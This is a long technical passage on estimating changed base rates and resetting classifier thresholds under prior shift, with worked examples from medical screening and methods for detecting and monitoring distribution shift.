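That gain depends on knowing the likelihood ratios of high scores. Almost nine-tenths of the information about the base rate comes from scores above 2.25, but a test set of 500 negatives would have only about six scores in that range.

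### Why the scores have to be calibrated

EM treats the classifier's probabilities as accurate. If the classifier in the small example had overstated every case's odds twofold, the estimate would have been 40% instead of 20%. If it had been overconfident, with every log-odds twice as large as it should be, the estimate would have been 25%. The first error, a constant shift in the log-odds, is therefore more damaging here, and temperature scaling does not remove it.

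Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) add the missing constant in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. Their *bias-corrected temperature scaling* divides the classifier's raw outputs by one number and adds a separate constant for each class. It fits all of these values on labelled data from the old population. With two classes, this amounts to the Platt scaling described in the last section. Across several datasets, EM with this kind of calibration outperformed black box shift estimation and a later version of that method.

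Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so the iterations can't get stuck at a lower local maximum, and any starting guess works if it gives every class a nonzero share. Their third addition was to estimate the old base rate used in the correction from the classifier's average predictions on held-out data from the old population, instead of from the counted class shares. Any remaining calibration error then partly cancels out.

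### Updating one case at a time

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replace the repeated averaging with a single ordered pass through the cases. Their method, LEIP, first counts the predicted classes of the cases with the most confident predictions to get provisional shares. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence. For each case, it corrects the prediction for the current shares, adds the most likely class to the count and updates the shares. Finally, it corrects the predictions for all the cases using the resulting shares and counts the most likely classes again.

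The method counts only the most likely class, so the probabilities can be somewhat wrong as long as the right class has the highest one. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on handwritten digits, with 50 simulated changes in the class shares for each setting. The table covers the most extreme changes on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration. It shows the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000, in the estimated ratios of new to old shares. RLLS is the later version of black box shift estimation, which adds a penalty to steady the matrix inversion.

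| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| A multiplier and a constant for each class | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Counting the raw predictions gave an error of 50. Calibration affected the results more than the choice between EM and LEIP did, and on the handwritten digits LEIP's lead over EM was often small. The ranking also depended on how Zhang and colleagues set the old shares. Without calibration, RLLS won when they used average predictions, as Alexandari and colleagues recommend, but EM and LEIP still won with the counted shares.

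These experiments use accurate classifiers and ten classes, and the method is much less suitable for a rare condition with overlapping scores. In the running example, even with perfect calibration and unlimited live data, it gives an estimate of 2.2% when the true base rate is 1%, and 1.7% when it is 0.1%. The estimates are too high because the confident cases include many false alarms, and the final step, which counts each case's most likely class, doesn't remove them all.

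Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting the classifier for the new class shares slightly raised accuracy under the most extreme changes but substantially lowered average recall, the unweighted mean of sensitivity across classes. They take this as a sign that such corrections need improvement. But a correct adjustment can have the same effect when every error counts equally, because it lowers sensitivity to rare classes to reduce the total number of errors.

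### Estimates that report their uncertainty

All the methods so far give a single number, which can look more certain than it is. Simulation is the simplest way to add an interval. Ausvet describes the sensitivity and specificity with beta distributions, which represent uncertainty about a proportion. If 36 of 1,000 negatives scored above the threshold, the false-positive rate gets a beta distribution with parameters 37 and 965. The user draws many pairs of rates from these distributions, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each pair, and looks at the spread of the results. Some draws may still give a negative base rate.

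*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) treats the base rate and the classifier's error rates as unknowns in one Bayesian model. Labelled counts narrow down the error rates, and live counts narrow down the base rate. The model only allows rates between 0 and 1, so it can't produce a negative estimate. It also needs no matrix inversion, so if the classifier can't distinguish two classes, the estimates of their shares remain uncertain.

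In an example with three classes, two of which the classifier could barely tell apart, black box shift estimation returned negative class shares. The Bayesian model estimated the combined share of the two similar classes well and showed that the data provided little information about how to divide it between them.

In another test, Ziegler and Czyż trained a classifier on breast tumour data and applied it to 150 cases, 30% of them malignant. The EM estimate was 28%, while counting the classifier's predictions gave 34%. Someone buying drugs on a large scale would plan differently for 28% than for 34%, so Ziegler and Czyż recommend planning from an interval that matches the buyer's tolerance for risk.

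They also tried a setting close to the running example, with normally distributed scores that overlapped less. They used 500 labelled cases of each class and 1,000 live cases, and grouped the scores into bins. Three bins gave a very wide interval, but five, seven or nine gave nearly the same result as a model of the full score distributions. Binning can therefore give a user more information from the scores than a single threshold does, without requiring calibrated probabilities.

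In the running example with 1,000 negatives, a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all base rates as equally likely would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.3%. The interval is wide because the data are weak, but reliable outside knowledge, such as past records, can narrow it. The average of the distribution, here about 1.4%, is enough to set a single threshold.

Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, presents a Bayesian method for problems with many classes. It pools information across similar classes, such as cars and buses, when some have few examples. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the differences between estimated and true class shares added up to 0.22, compared with 0.71 for the best competing method.

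The comparison deserves some caution because the same table lists a total difference of 2.10 for EM, although the differences between two valid sets of shares can't add up to more than 2. Kimura's results also measure how close the estimates were, not how often the intervals contained the true value. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) compares methods on both the width of their intervals and how often they contain the true value, which is the more useful test for anyone relying on those intervals. With only two classes, Kimura's smoothing can borrow only from the opposite class, so it pulls the estimated base rate towards 50%.

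*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) adds to EM a prior distribution over the class shares, which the method adjusts as it runs. Hu and Barria trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with very uneven class shares and tested it on differently uneven ones. In the most uneven test, the new method's error, measured by a standard distance between distributions, was 0.18, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier method and 1.58 for maximum likelihood without a prior.

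A second version updates the estimate after every case, which suits the continuous monitoring discussed later. In Hu and Barria's CIFAR-100 tests, the estimate settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 cases. Both versions return a single estimate, and Hu and Barria don't report intervals, though they derive a theoretical lower limit on the variance.

### Estimating and reclassifying in turn

A laboratory that runs a new antibody test in an epidemic has to estimate the prevalence and classify the samples at the same time. Patrone and Kearsley (2020), in *Classification Under Uncertainty*, developed a procedure for this at NIST, using a COVID-19 test that measures two kinds of antibody. They first fitted curves to the measurements from 58 known positives and 343 known negatives. The procedure then goes as follows:

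1. Draw the boundary between positive and negative results that would be best at a prevalence of 50%.
2. Count the share of new samples on the positive side.
3. Estimate the prevalence with the Rogan–Gladen formula, taking the sensitivity and false-positive rate from the fitted curves.
4. Move the boundary to where a sample is equally likely to be positive or negative at the estimated prevalence.

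Patrone and Kearsley treat both errors as equally bad. If one error is worse than the other, the boundary in step 4 would be where the probability of being positive equals the action probability.

If the curves are right, the estimate in step 3 is correct on average at any threshold, but a better threshold makes it less noisy. In the running example, with a base rate of 1%, known error rates and 10,000 live cases, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points at the old threshold of −0.5 and 0.37 at 1.8. It is therefore worth repeating steps 2 and 3 after moving the threshold. The formula is still needed each time, because the share of cases classified as positive would underestimate the base rate once the threshold is strict.

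Patrone and Kearsley tested the procedure on about a million simulated samples, of which 100 were positive. After one update, it missed about 15 positives and raised few false alarms, if any. The estimated prevalence was within 1% of the true value in that run, but the estimate varied by roughly 40% across repeated simulations.

The simulated samples came from the same fitted curves that the procedure used, so the false-positive rate was known exactly. A real laboratory would have to estimate it from 343 negatives. Even if none of them crossed the boundary, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate would be almost 0.9% by the rule of three, nearly 90 times the simulated prevalence of about 0.01%. Any tighter estimate would depend on the shape of the fitted curve, and Patrone and Kearsley acknowledge that choosing it involves judgment when data are limited.

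They also offer an option for laboratories that know only a range for the prevalence. A sample counts as positive if it would be positive even at the lowest prevalence in the range, and negative if it would be negative even at the highest. The laboratory holds back the remaining samples for further testing. With a range from 1% to 90%, only a small region of measurements fell between the two boundaries, because this test clearly separates most positives from most negatives.

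### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on which labels are available and how well the classifier separates the classes.

| Available data | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enough live labels to find about ten positives | Random sample | Reviewers' own false positives |
| Flags only, with error rates measured on thousands of negatives | Rogan–Gladen estimator | Small errors in the false-positive rate |
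| Several classes and unreliable probabilities | Black box shift estimation, with negative shares ruled out | Classes the classifier confuses |
| Probabilities, and old labels for fitting a multiplier and a constant | EM | Poor calibration at high scores |
| Many classes and an accurate, calibrated classifier | LEIP | Rare classes with overlapping scores |
| Few labels, or useful outside knowledge of the base rate | Bayesian model with binned scores | Results that depend on the prior |
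| Well-measured score distributions and a need to classify the same batch | Patrone and Kearsley's procedure | Fitted curves that are wrong in the tails |

For a rare condition, a team that can get any live labels should usually start with a random sample, even if it also uses one of the other methods. In the running example, a few hundred labels give a better estimate of the base rate than thousands of unlabelled cases combined with an old test set. The sample also provides new negatives from the deployment population, which the team can use to check the false-positive rate that the other methods rely on.

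## Checking that only the base rate has changed

Correcting the odds, counting flags and running EM all rely on positives and negatives still scoring as they did on the test set. If they don't, correcting the threshold can do more harm than leaving it alone. Suppose that in the running example the base rate stays at 1%, but new equipment adds 0.5 to every score. The classifier separates the classes as well as before, and the right threshold rises from 1.8 to 2.3. But the old threshold now flags 10.3% of cases instead of 4.1%, which the Rogan–Gladen estimator converts to a base rate of 12.4%. A user who believed that figure would lower the threshold to 0.48.

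| Threshold | Cost per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 2.3, correct for the new scores | 1,200 |
| 1.8, left alone | 1,440 |
| 0.48, "corrected" for a base rate of 12.4% | 5,080 |
| None (flag nobody) | 2,000 |

### When the condition produces the features

Prior shift is most plausible when the condition produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of seasonal flu in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. More people catch flu in January, but there is no obvious reason why each patient's symptoms should be different. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls predicting a cause from its effects an *anticausal* problem, a distinction that goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012).

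When the features cause the condition, a change in the base rate usually changes the mix of cases within each class too. Suppose smokers have a 10% risk of some disease and everyone else has a 1% risk. If the share of smokers rises from 20% to 60%, the base rate rises from 2.8% to 6.4%. The share of smokers among healthy people also rises, from 19% to 58%, so prior shift does not hold. The odds correction would raise a smoker's probability from 10% to 21%, although a smoker's actual risk is still 10%.

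Even when a disease does produce the features, other things can change along with its prevalence. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates three of them from prevalence shift:

- *Acquisition shift*: a new scanner or imaging protocol makes the same anatomy look different.
- *Manifestation shift*: the disease itself takes a different physical form.
- *Annotation shift*: doctors label the same image differently.

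According to the same paper, correcting for manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the disease has changed, and correcting for annotation shift may require experts to relabel some of the data.

Sometimes the prior-shift assumption fails for the whole population but holds within groups. If a disease spreads only among older people, the typical patient becomes older and may have different symptoms. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) therefore assumes only that the distribution of the remaining features stays the same among people who share a disease status and a characteristic such as age. A user can then correct each age group's probabilities with that group's base rate, but has to estimate several base rates instead of one.

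### A breast-screening threshold, seven years on

In British breast screening, an AI system's scores shifted while the base rate stayed the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammogram-reading system at two London screening services from late 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. The researchers had set each service's threshold using data from around 2016. After about two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%, and the system was supposed to stay within two percentage points of those rates.

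Screening found cancer in 0.79% of women in the 2023 deployment, the same share as in the older data from these two services, so cancer had not become more common. The system separated the classes equally well in both periods, with an AUC of 0.98.

An estimator based on the flag rate would have reported a very large rise in cancer. In the older data from five services, the system flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening found and 5.9% of the other women. It flagged 6.5% of women overall, which the Rogan–Gladen formula converts to a base rate of 0.7%, about right. For the two services in 2023, the same formula gives

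(11.3% − 5.9%) / (91.3% − 5.9%) = 6.3%

(12.3% − 5.9%) / (91.3% − 5.9%) = 7.5%

These estimates are about nine times the true rates of 0.71% and 0.83%. The arithmetic is only illustrative, because it uses error rates averaged over five services. But even if the false-positive rate at these two had been 8% all along, the estimates would still be 4% and 5%.

Adjusting the threshold to the estimated base rate would have meant lowering it and recalling even more healthy women. Kelly and colleagues instead raised it, and the system then flagged 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second, which was still more than five percentage points above the human first reader's rate.

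The human readers' recall rate is a useful check, because a ninefold rise in cancer would have been hard for them to miss. They examined the same women and recalled no more than 5.5% of them, the rate for first readers in the older data.

Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes for the drift, including newer machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a changing mix of cases. The evidence on machines is fairly direct. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia, although Hologic makes both. The evidence that sensitivity held up is weaker, because the 2023 deployment included only 73 cancers.

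Machines from different manufacturers can differ even more. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold of a commercial system to 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The system flagged 5.0% of mammograms from a Philips model and 23.5% from a Siemens model, although screening had found cancer at similar rates on both (5.7 and 5.3 per 1,000). With error rates pooled across all machines, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a cancer rate of −20% for the Philips model and 8% for the Siemens model. Each model contributed more than 5,000 mammograms, so chance can't explain an estimate so far below zero, and the assumed error rates must be wrong.

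### Sensitivity and specificity that vary with prevalence

Under prior shift, a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but in practice they often change with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of one medical test. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. Overall, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

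The differences can be large enough to change decisions. One of those meta-analyses covered CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82% across the studies, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. For a hospital with a prevalence of 25%, the error rates estimated at 82% prevalence give a precision of 44%, while those estimated at 25% give 88%.

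A later analysis of 6,909 diagnostic accuracy studies found the same fall in specificity, along with a rise in sensitivity. It compared the quarter of each test's studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the highest-prevalence quarter, the odds of flagging a positive were 47% higher and the odds of clearing a negative were 53% lower. A test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate in the lowest quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and a 19% false-positive rate in the highest.

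Adding positives to a population can't alone change how a test scores each of them, so something else has to vary along with prevalence. The usual explanation is the *spectrum* of cases. People who come to a hospital with symptoms tend to have more advanced disease than people whose disease is found by screening, and advanced disease is easier to detect. Suppose mild cases score 1 on average and severe cases score 3, with the same spread as in the running example. At the threshold of 1.8, the classifier catches 21% of mild cases and 88% of severe ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 75% in a clinic where a fifth of the positives are mild, but 35% in a screening programme where four-fifths are.

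Referral also changes the mix of negatives. Family doctors refer patients who look as if they might have the disease, so the healthy people in a specialist clinic resemble the sick ones more than healthy people in general do. The clinic therefore has a higher false-positive rate as well as a higher base rate.

Errors in the reference labels can produce the same pattern without any change in the test. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the reference standard wrongly labels 2% of negatives as positive. At a base rate of 50%, nearly all the labelled positives are real, and the measured sensitivity is 93%. At a base rate of 1%, about two-thirds of the labelled positives are really negatives, and the measured sensitivity falls to 35%.

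A label can also mean different things at different hospitals. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes an analysis of dementia codes in US hospital claims. Non-specific codes appeared in more than 75% of dementia hospitalisations in every state, and patients who first received a specific code often got a non-specific one later. A code backed by brain imaging and a specialist's opinion is better evidence of dementia than the same code from a rushed emergency department. The group proposes adjusting each prediction for the quality of the patient's records, but it has tested this only on synthetic data.

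Part of the association with prevalence may come from how people choose tests. CMAJ's *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a published response to the analysis of 6,909 studies, points out that the studies cover different tests for different conditions, and that a rare condition calls for very high specificity. Doctors who use a stricter cut-off where a disease is rare would get lower sensitivity and higher specificity, matching the pattern in the data. The analysis compared studies within the same meta-analysis, so differences between diseases can't explain the result, but differences in cut-offs could.

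Whatever the cause, someone who moves a test from a clinic to a screening programme should expect it to miss more cases than its sensitivity in the clinic implies. It may also raise fewer false alarms than its specificity there implies.

### Comparing scores within each class

The most direct check is to label some live cases and compare their scores with the old scores for the same class. In the running example, about 32 labelled cases from a class give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 in its average score, if the old average is well known. At a base rate of 1%, finding 32 positives means labelling about 3,200 randomly chosen cases, while about 32 are enough to check the negatives.

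A small random sample will catch a change of scanner, which moves everyone's scores, but it can easily miss a change in the disease. Labelling high-scoring cases first would find positives faster, but the team would then have to reweight the positives' scores before comparing them with those from testing.

The shape of a distribution can also change while its average stays the same. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Dolin and colleagues recommend the *Anderson–Darling test* when differences in the tails matter, as they do for a rare condition, because its threshold is far into the upper tail of the negatives.

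Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer a test called DetectShift that uses all of a case's features as well as its label:

1. Pool the labelled old and live cases, and set some aside for the test.
2. Train a second classifier on the rest to tell live cases from old ones, and use it to estimate how much the two populations differ.
3. Subtract the part of the difference that comes from the change in class shares. The remainder is the difference within classes.
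4. Shuffle the "old" and "live" marks among the positives, and separately among the negatives, then recalculate. Repeat this many times.
5. If the shuffled marks rarely give a difference as large as the real ones do, conclude that cases have changed within at least one class.

Shuffling within each class keeps the class shares fixed, so a change in the base rate can't trigger the test. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the test's false-alarm rate is no higher than the chosen significance level. They measure differences between distributions by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard choice. It splits exactly into a part from differences within classes and a part from differences in class shares, so a user can see which is larger.

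DetectShift still needs labelled live cases, and with only ten live positives it is unlikely to detect a change in the positive class. It can also flag changes that don't affect the threshold. Setting a threshold only requires the distribution of scores within each class to stay the same, so a new border around every image is harmless if it doesn't change the scores.

### Checks that need no labels

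If only the base rate has changed, the live scores are a mixture of the two old class distributions in new proportions, as *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) explains. A user can test whether any such mixture fits the live scores. A simple way is to estimate the base rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula at several thresholds. If only the base rate has changed, the estimates should agree apart from sampling noise. The table compares a real rise in the base rate to 10% with the equipment change from the start of this section, which left the base rate at 1%.

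| Threshold used for counting | Estimate after a rise to 10% | Estimate after every score rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 23% |
| 1.8 | 10% | 12% |
| 3.0 | 10% | 5% |

No single base rate fits the last column, so the user should not apply a base-rate correction. The user at 1.8 could not have learned this from "12%" alone.

This check can't detect a change that affects the scores in the same way as a new base rate. Suppose that the base rate stays at 1%, but a tenth of the negatives start to score like positives, perhaps because people begin to use the wording of threats in harmless posts. The scores are then exactly what a base rate of 10.9% would produce, and every threshold gives that estimate. People who adapt to a filter, discussed under content moderation, can make the estimate too low by making positives score like negatives.

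It is also poor at detecting changes among rare positives. If the disease becomes milder and the average score of positives falls from 2 to 1.5, sensitivity at the threshold of 1.8 drops from 58% to 38%. At a base rate of 1%, this lowers the expected number of flags per 10,000 cases from 414 by about 20, which is roughly one standard deviation of the random variation in that number.

Lipton and colleagues also test whether the base rate has changed by comparing the classifier's outputs on old and live cases. The test assumes that any shift is in the base rate alone, so a new scanner can produce a positive result as easily as an epidemic can.

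Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to identify the type of shift by combining the classifier's outputs with a broader description of each image. The description comes from a second neural network that learned from unlabelled images, so it includes details that the classifier may ignore. Their method first tests whether the outputs or the descriptions have changed. If either has, it estimates the new prevalence and resamples the old images to match. It then compares the two sets again:

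- If the descriptions now match, it reports a prevalence shift.
- If they still differ, but adjusting the prevalence has removed a difference in the outputs, it reports a mixed shift.
- Otherwise, it reports a covariate shift, such as a new scanner or a different patient population.

On chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method identified simulated prevalence shifts correctly 85% of the time with 500 live images and 95% with 1,000. It identified mixed shifts correctly 85% of the time with 1,000 images. It needed the image descriptions to find covariate shifts. Tests on the classifier's outputs alone detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of women to men in the X-ray data and only a quarter of scanner changes in a set of 250 mammogram exams.

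These results are encouraging for common conditions but leave the question open for rare ones. At the London services' cancer rate, 500 women would include about four with cancer, too few to detect even a doubling of that rate. The method also estimates the new prevalence by assuming prior shift, which is what it is supposed to test. If a new scanner's effect on the outputs is close enough to that of a rise in prevalence, the outputs will match after the adjustment, and the method will classify the change as a mixed shift even though only the scanner has changed. It has no category for a disease that looks different or for labels that have changed meaning.

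Another approach is to test whether the classifier has become less accurate, whatever the cause. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) train a second model to estimate the chance that each prediction is correct, then test whether the average estimate on live data is within a chosen margin of the average on test data. On satellite images, this detected every accuracy loss of more than 3%. But they acknowledge that nobody can ensure the second model's probabilities are right on live data without assumptions about how those data differ. They also designed the method for covariate shift, and accuracy is a weak measure when the condition is rare.

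### When the check fails

If the scores have moved but still separate the classes well, local recalibration may be enough. Kelly and colleagues expect that resetting the threshold can compensate for moderate drift, but that large changes in how the images are made may require retraining. Where machines differ, each can have its own threshold. Blum and colleagues replaced a general threshold of 23, on a scale from 0 to 100, with 16 for the Philips model, 30 for the GE model and 37 for the Siemens model. The share of mammograms flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, and sensitivity rose from 83.8% to 85.4%. They chose and tested these thresholds on the same mammograms, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

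Recalibration is also possible without labels. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) stretch and shift the scores from a new scanner until their overall distribution matches that of the old scanner's scores. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough to do this. On one unfamiliar scanner, the correction raised the gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate from 0.30 to 0.65.

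This method makes the opposite assumption to a base-rate correction. It treats any change in the overall score distribution as the scanner's effect, so the flag rate always returns to its old level. If the base rate has risen, aligning the scores will hide the rise and move the threshold in the wrong direction, as a fixed review capacity does. Kelly and colleagues took a similar risk when they reset the threshold from recall rates before the cancer results were available. The risk was reasonable because human readers were assessing the same women and had not recalled more of them.

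With a *fresh labelled sample*, the user doesn't have to choose between these assumptions, because they can measure both the base rate and the false-positive rate. In the running example, 400 random live cases would include about 396 negatives. The user could measure the shift of 0.5 in their average score with a standard error of 0.05, and then move the threshold to 2.3 with some confidence, if the positives had shifted by the same amount. Checking the positives takes much longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers, more than twice as many as their deployment found in about two months.

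Retraining makes sense when the classifier no longer separates the classes well, since changing the threshold cannot improve the separation. It requires labelled cases from the new population, including enough positives to learn from, and the new model then needs its own test and threshold.

Until a retrained model is ready, or if nobody can collect the labels, the remaining option is to *suspend* the classifier and return to whatever people did before. The suspension can cover only part of a system. Even with a separate threshold for the Philips model, the Swiss classifier missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on that model, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may have to be used without AI.

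## Monitoring and updating the threshold

The drift at the London screening services was detected within about two weeks because human readers were assessing the same women. Few classifiers run alongside human readers in this way. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

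### What the signals show

Suppose the threshold in the running example is set at 2.15 for a base rate of 0.5%, and the base rate then doubles to 1%. The table shows what a team would see per 10,000 cases.

| Signal | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 180 | 201 |
| Flags that reviewers confirm as positive | 22 | 44 |
| Precision | 12% | 22% |
| Misses among 500 randomly audited unflagged cases | 1.4 | 2.9 |

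The flag rate takes no extra work to collect, but it hardly moves when the base rate doubles, because most flags are false alarms. If every score also fell by 0.05, a twentieth of a standard deviation, the number of flags would not change. If every score rose by 0.05 and the base rate stayed the same, the flag rate would rise as much as it does when the base rate doubles. A steady flag rate is therefore poor evidence that the base rate is steady.

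The full distribution of scores is more informative than a single estimated base rate, because a new base rate and new equipment usually change the distribution in different ways, as the last section showed. The single estimate is easier to plot but doesn't show whether the base rate or the equipment changed.

The number of confirmed positives doubles when the base rate doubles, but it also increases if the condition becomes more severe and easier to detect, or if reviewers confirm cases more readily. Plotting confirmed positives next to precision helps distinguish a rise in the base rate, which increases both, from a rise in harmless lookalikes, which lowers precision but leaves the number of confirmed positives level.

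Random audits are the only signal in the table that comes from cases scored below the threshold. Each audit is expected to find one to three misses, so a single audit is weak evidence of whether the number of misses has doubled, and teams have to pool several.

### Detecting a doubling

Suppose the classifier handles 1,000 cases a day and the team monitors the number of flags.

The team first needs a *reference window*, a period that represents normal conditions. It must be long enough to measure the flag rate precisely, because the doubling changes that rate by only 0.21 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of the reference flag rate is 0.13 percentage points. With 100,000 cases, or 100 days, it falls to 0.04.

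The window should also stay fixed. *Conformal test martingales*, an established family of monitors, compare each new case with all earlier ones. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that after a change, new cases join the comparison group and make later cases look less unusual. Its method instead ranks each new case against a fixed reference sample.

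Next, the team has to decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm from the monitor. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated every week on new data, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. One remedy is to fix the review dates in advance and divide the allowed false-alarm probability among them, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does. With 52 weekly reviews and a 5% limit for the year, each review gets about 0.1%. If each review has enough data, a large enough change will almost certainly trigger an alarm within about one data window plus one review interval.

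A *sequential test* lets the team look every day. The classic one is the CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

today's evidence = ln[P(today's flags | base rate 1%) / P(today's flags | base rate 0.5%)]

total = yesterday's total + today's evidence, or zero if that is negative

On a day with 1,000 cases, the evidence added to the total is 0.114 × flags − 2.17. An ordinary day with 18 flags lowers the total by about 0.1, and a day with 30 flags raises it by 1.25. An alarm set to sound when the total passes about 3.3 gives a false alarm about once a year on average. It takes about 24 days to detect the doubling and about two days to detect a jump to 5%.

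The next table shows roughly how many days it takes to detect the doubling with other signals and case volumes, with the false-alarm rate held at one a year.

| Cases per day | Flags | All scores | Random labels for 10% of cases | Confirmed positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 65 | 65 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Confirmed positives are the fastest signal and often take the least extra work, since someone is already reviewing the flags. These times assume that labels arrive the same day, so any delay in review adds to them. They also assume that the reference is exact. If the reference flag rate was estimated from 10,000 cases and was one standard error too low, the flag monitor would raise a false alarm about every six weeks.

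The total never falls below zero. If it could, 200 quiet days would build up so much evidence against a change that a doubling on day 201 would take more than 200 further days to detect.

Many recent monitors treat the same evidence as a bet. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets each day that a change has happened, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. This is a stronger guarantee than one false alarm a year, but a simple bet of this kind also has trouble detecting late changes, because the stake has shrunk by then.

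A sliding window reacts faster to late changes because it forgets old data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that its sliding-window version has no false-alarm guarantee that holds for all time. That version sets its alarm level by simulating periods without a change, which controls false alarms only over a fixed horizon.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a monitor that controls the average time to a false alarm and learns which kind of change to bet on. On three real datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe, these monitors detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm rate. As few as 30 reference cases were enough to control false alarms. Learning what to look for is less useful for a base-rate shift, because the scores change in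 a predictable way under prior shift.

### Alarms for harm

Some real changes are not worth acting on, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes raising an alarm only when a model's risk, its average loss from errors, rises too far above its level under normal conditions. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also tracks risk. It aims to control false alarms partly because an alarm may trigger costly precautions.

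It makes more sense to monitor how much a better threshold would save than whether risk has risen. *Deciding When to Decide* takes a similar approach by testing whether the current decision has become worse than the best available one by more than a set tolerance. When the base rate in the running example doubles, the cost per 10,000 cases rises from about 720 to 1,280, mostly because there are more positives to miss. Moving the threshold would reduce the new cost by only about 80, so a monitor that tracked risk would trigger an alert even though the threshold is nearly right.

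By this measure, a delay of 24 days is tolerable. Over 24,000 cases, the old threshold leads to about 190 more units of loss than the right one, which is equivalent to nine or ten misses.

### When reviewers see only the flags

If reviewers check only flagged cases, nobody learns about the positives the classifier missed. This *selective-label problem* becomes dangerous when the team estimates the base rate from confirmed positives.

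Suppose the base rate is 1% and the threshold is 1.8. Reviewers confirm 58 of the 100 positives in every 10,000 cases, so a careless team records a base rate of 0.58% and raises the threshold to 2.08. The classifier now catches only 47 positives, which the team reads as a further fall in the base rate. If the team keeps updating this way, the threshold settles at 2.27, with an apparent base rate of 0.39% and a cost 11% higher than necessary.

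At a true base rate of 0.1% it does not settle:

| Update | Threshold | Sensitivity | Apparent base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.96 | 17% | 0.017% |
| 1 | 3.84 | 3.3% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 4.67 | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 3 | 5.74 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

After three updates the classifier flags almost nobody, and the team's records show a condition that has all but disappeared.

A small random sample of unflagged cases prevents this. Each labelled case should count as one divided by its chance of being chosen for review. Take 10,000 cases at the 1% base rate, with 414 flags. Reviewers check all the flags, so each counts once, and they confirm 58. They also label 500 of the 9,586 unflagged cases, chosen at random, so each of those stands for 9,586 / 500, or about 19 cases. If they find two positives, the calculation is

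estimated misses = 2 × 19.2 = 38

estimated base rate = (58 + 38) / 10,000 = 0.96%

estimated sensitivity = 58 / (58 + 38) = 60%

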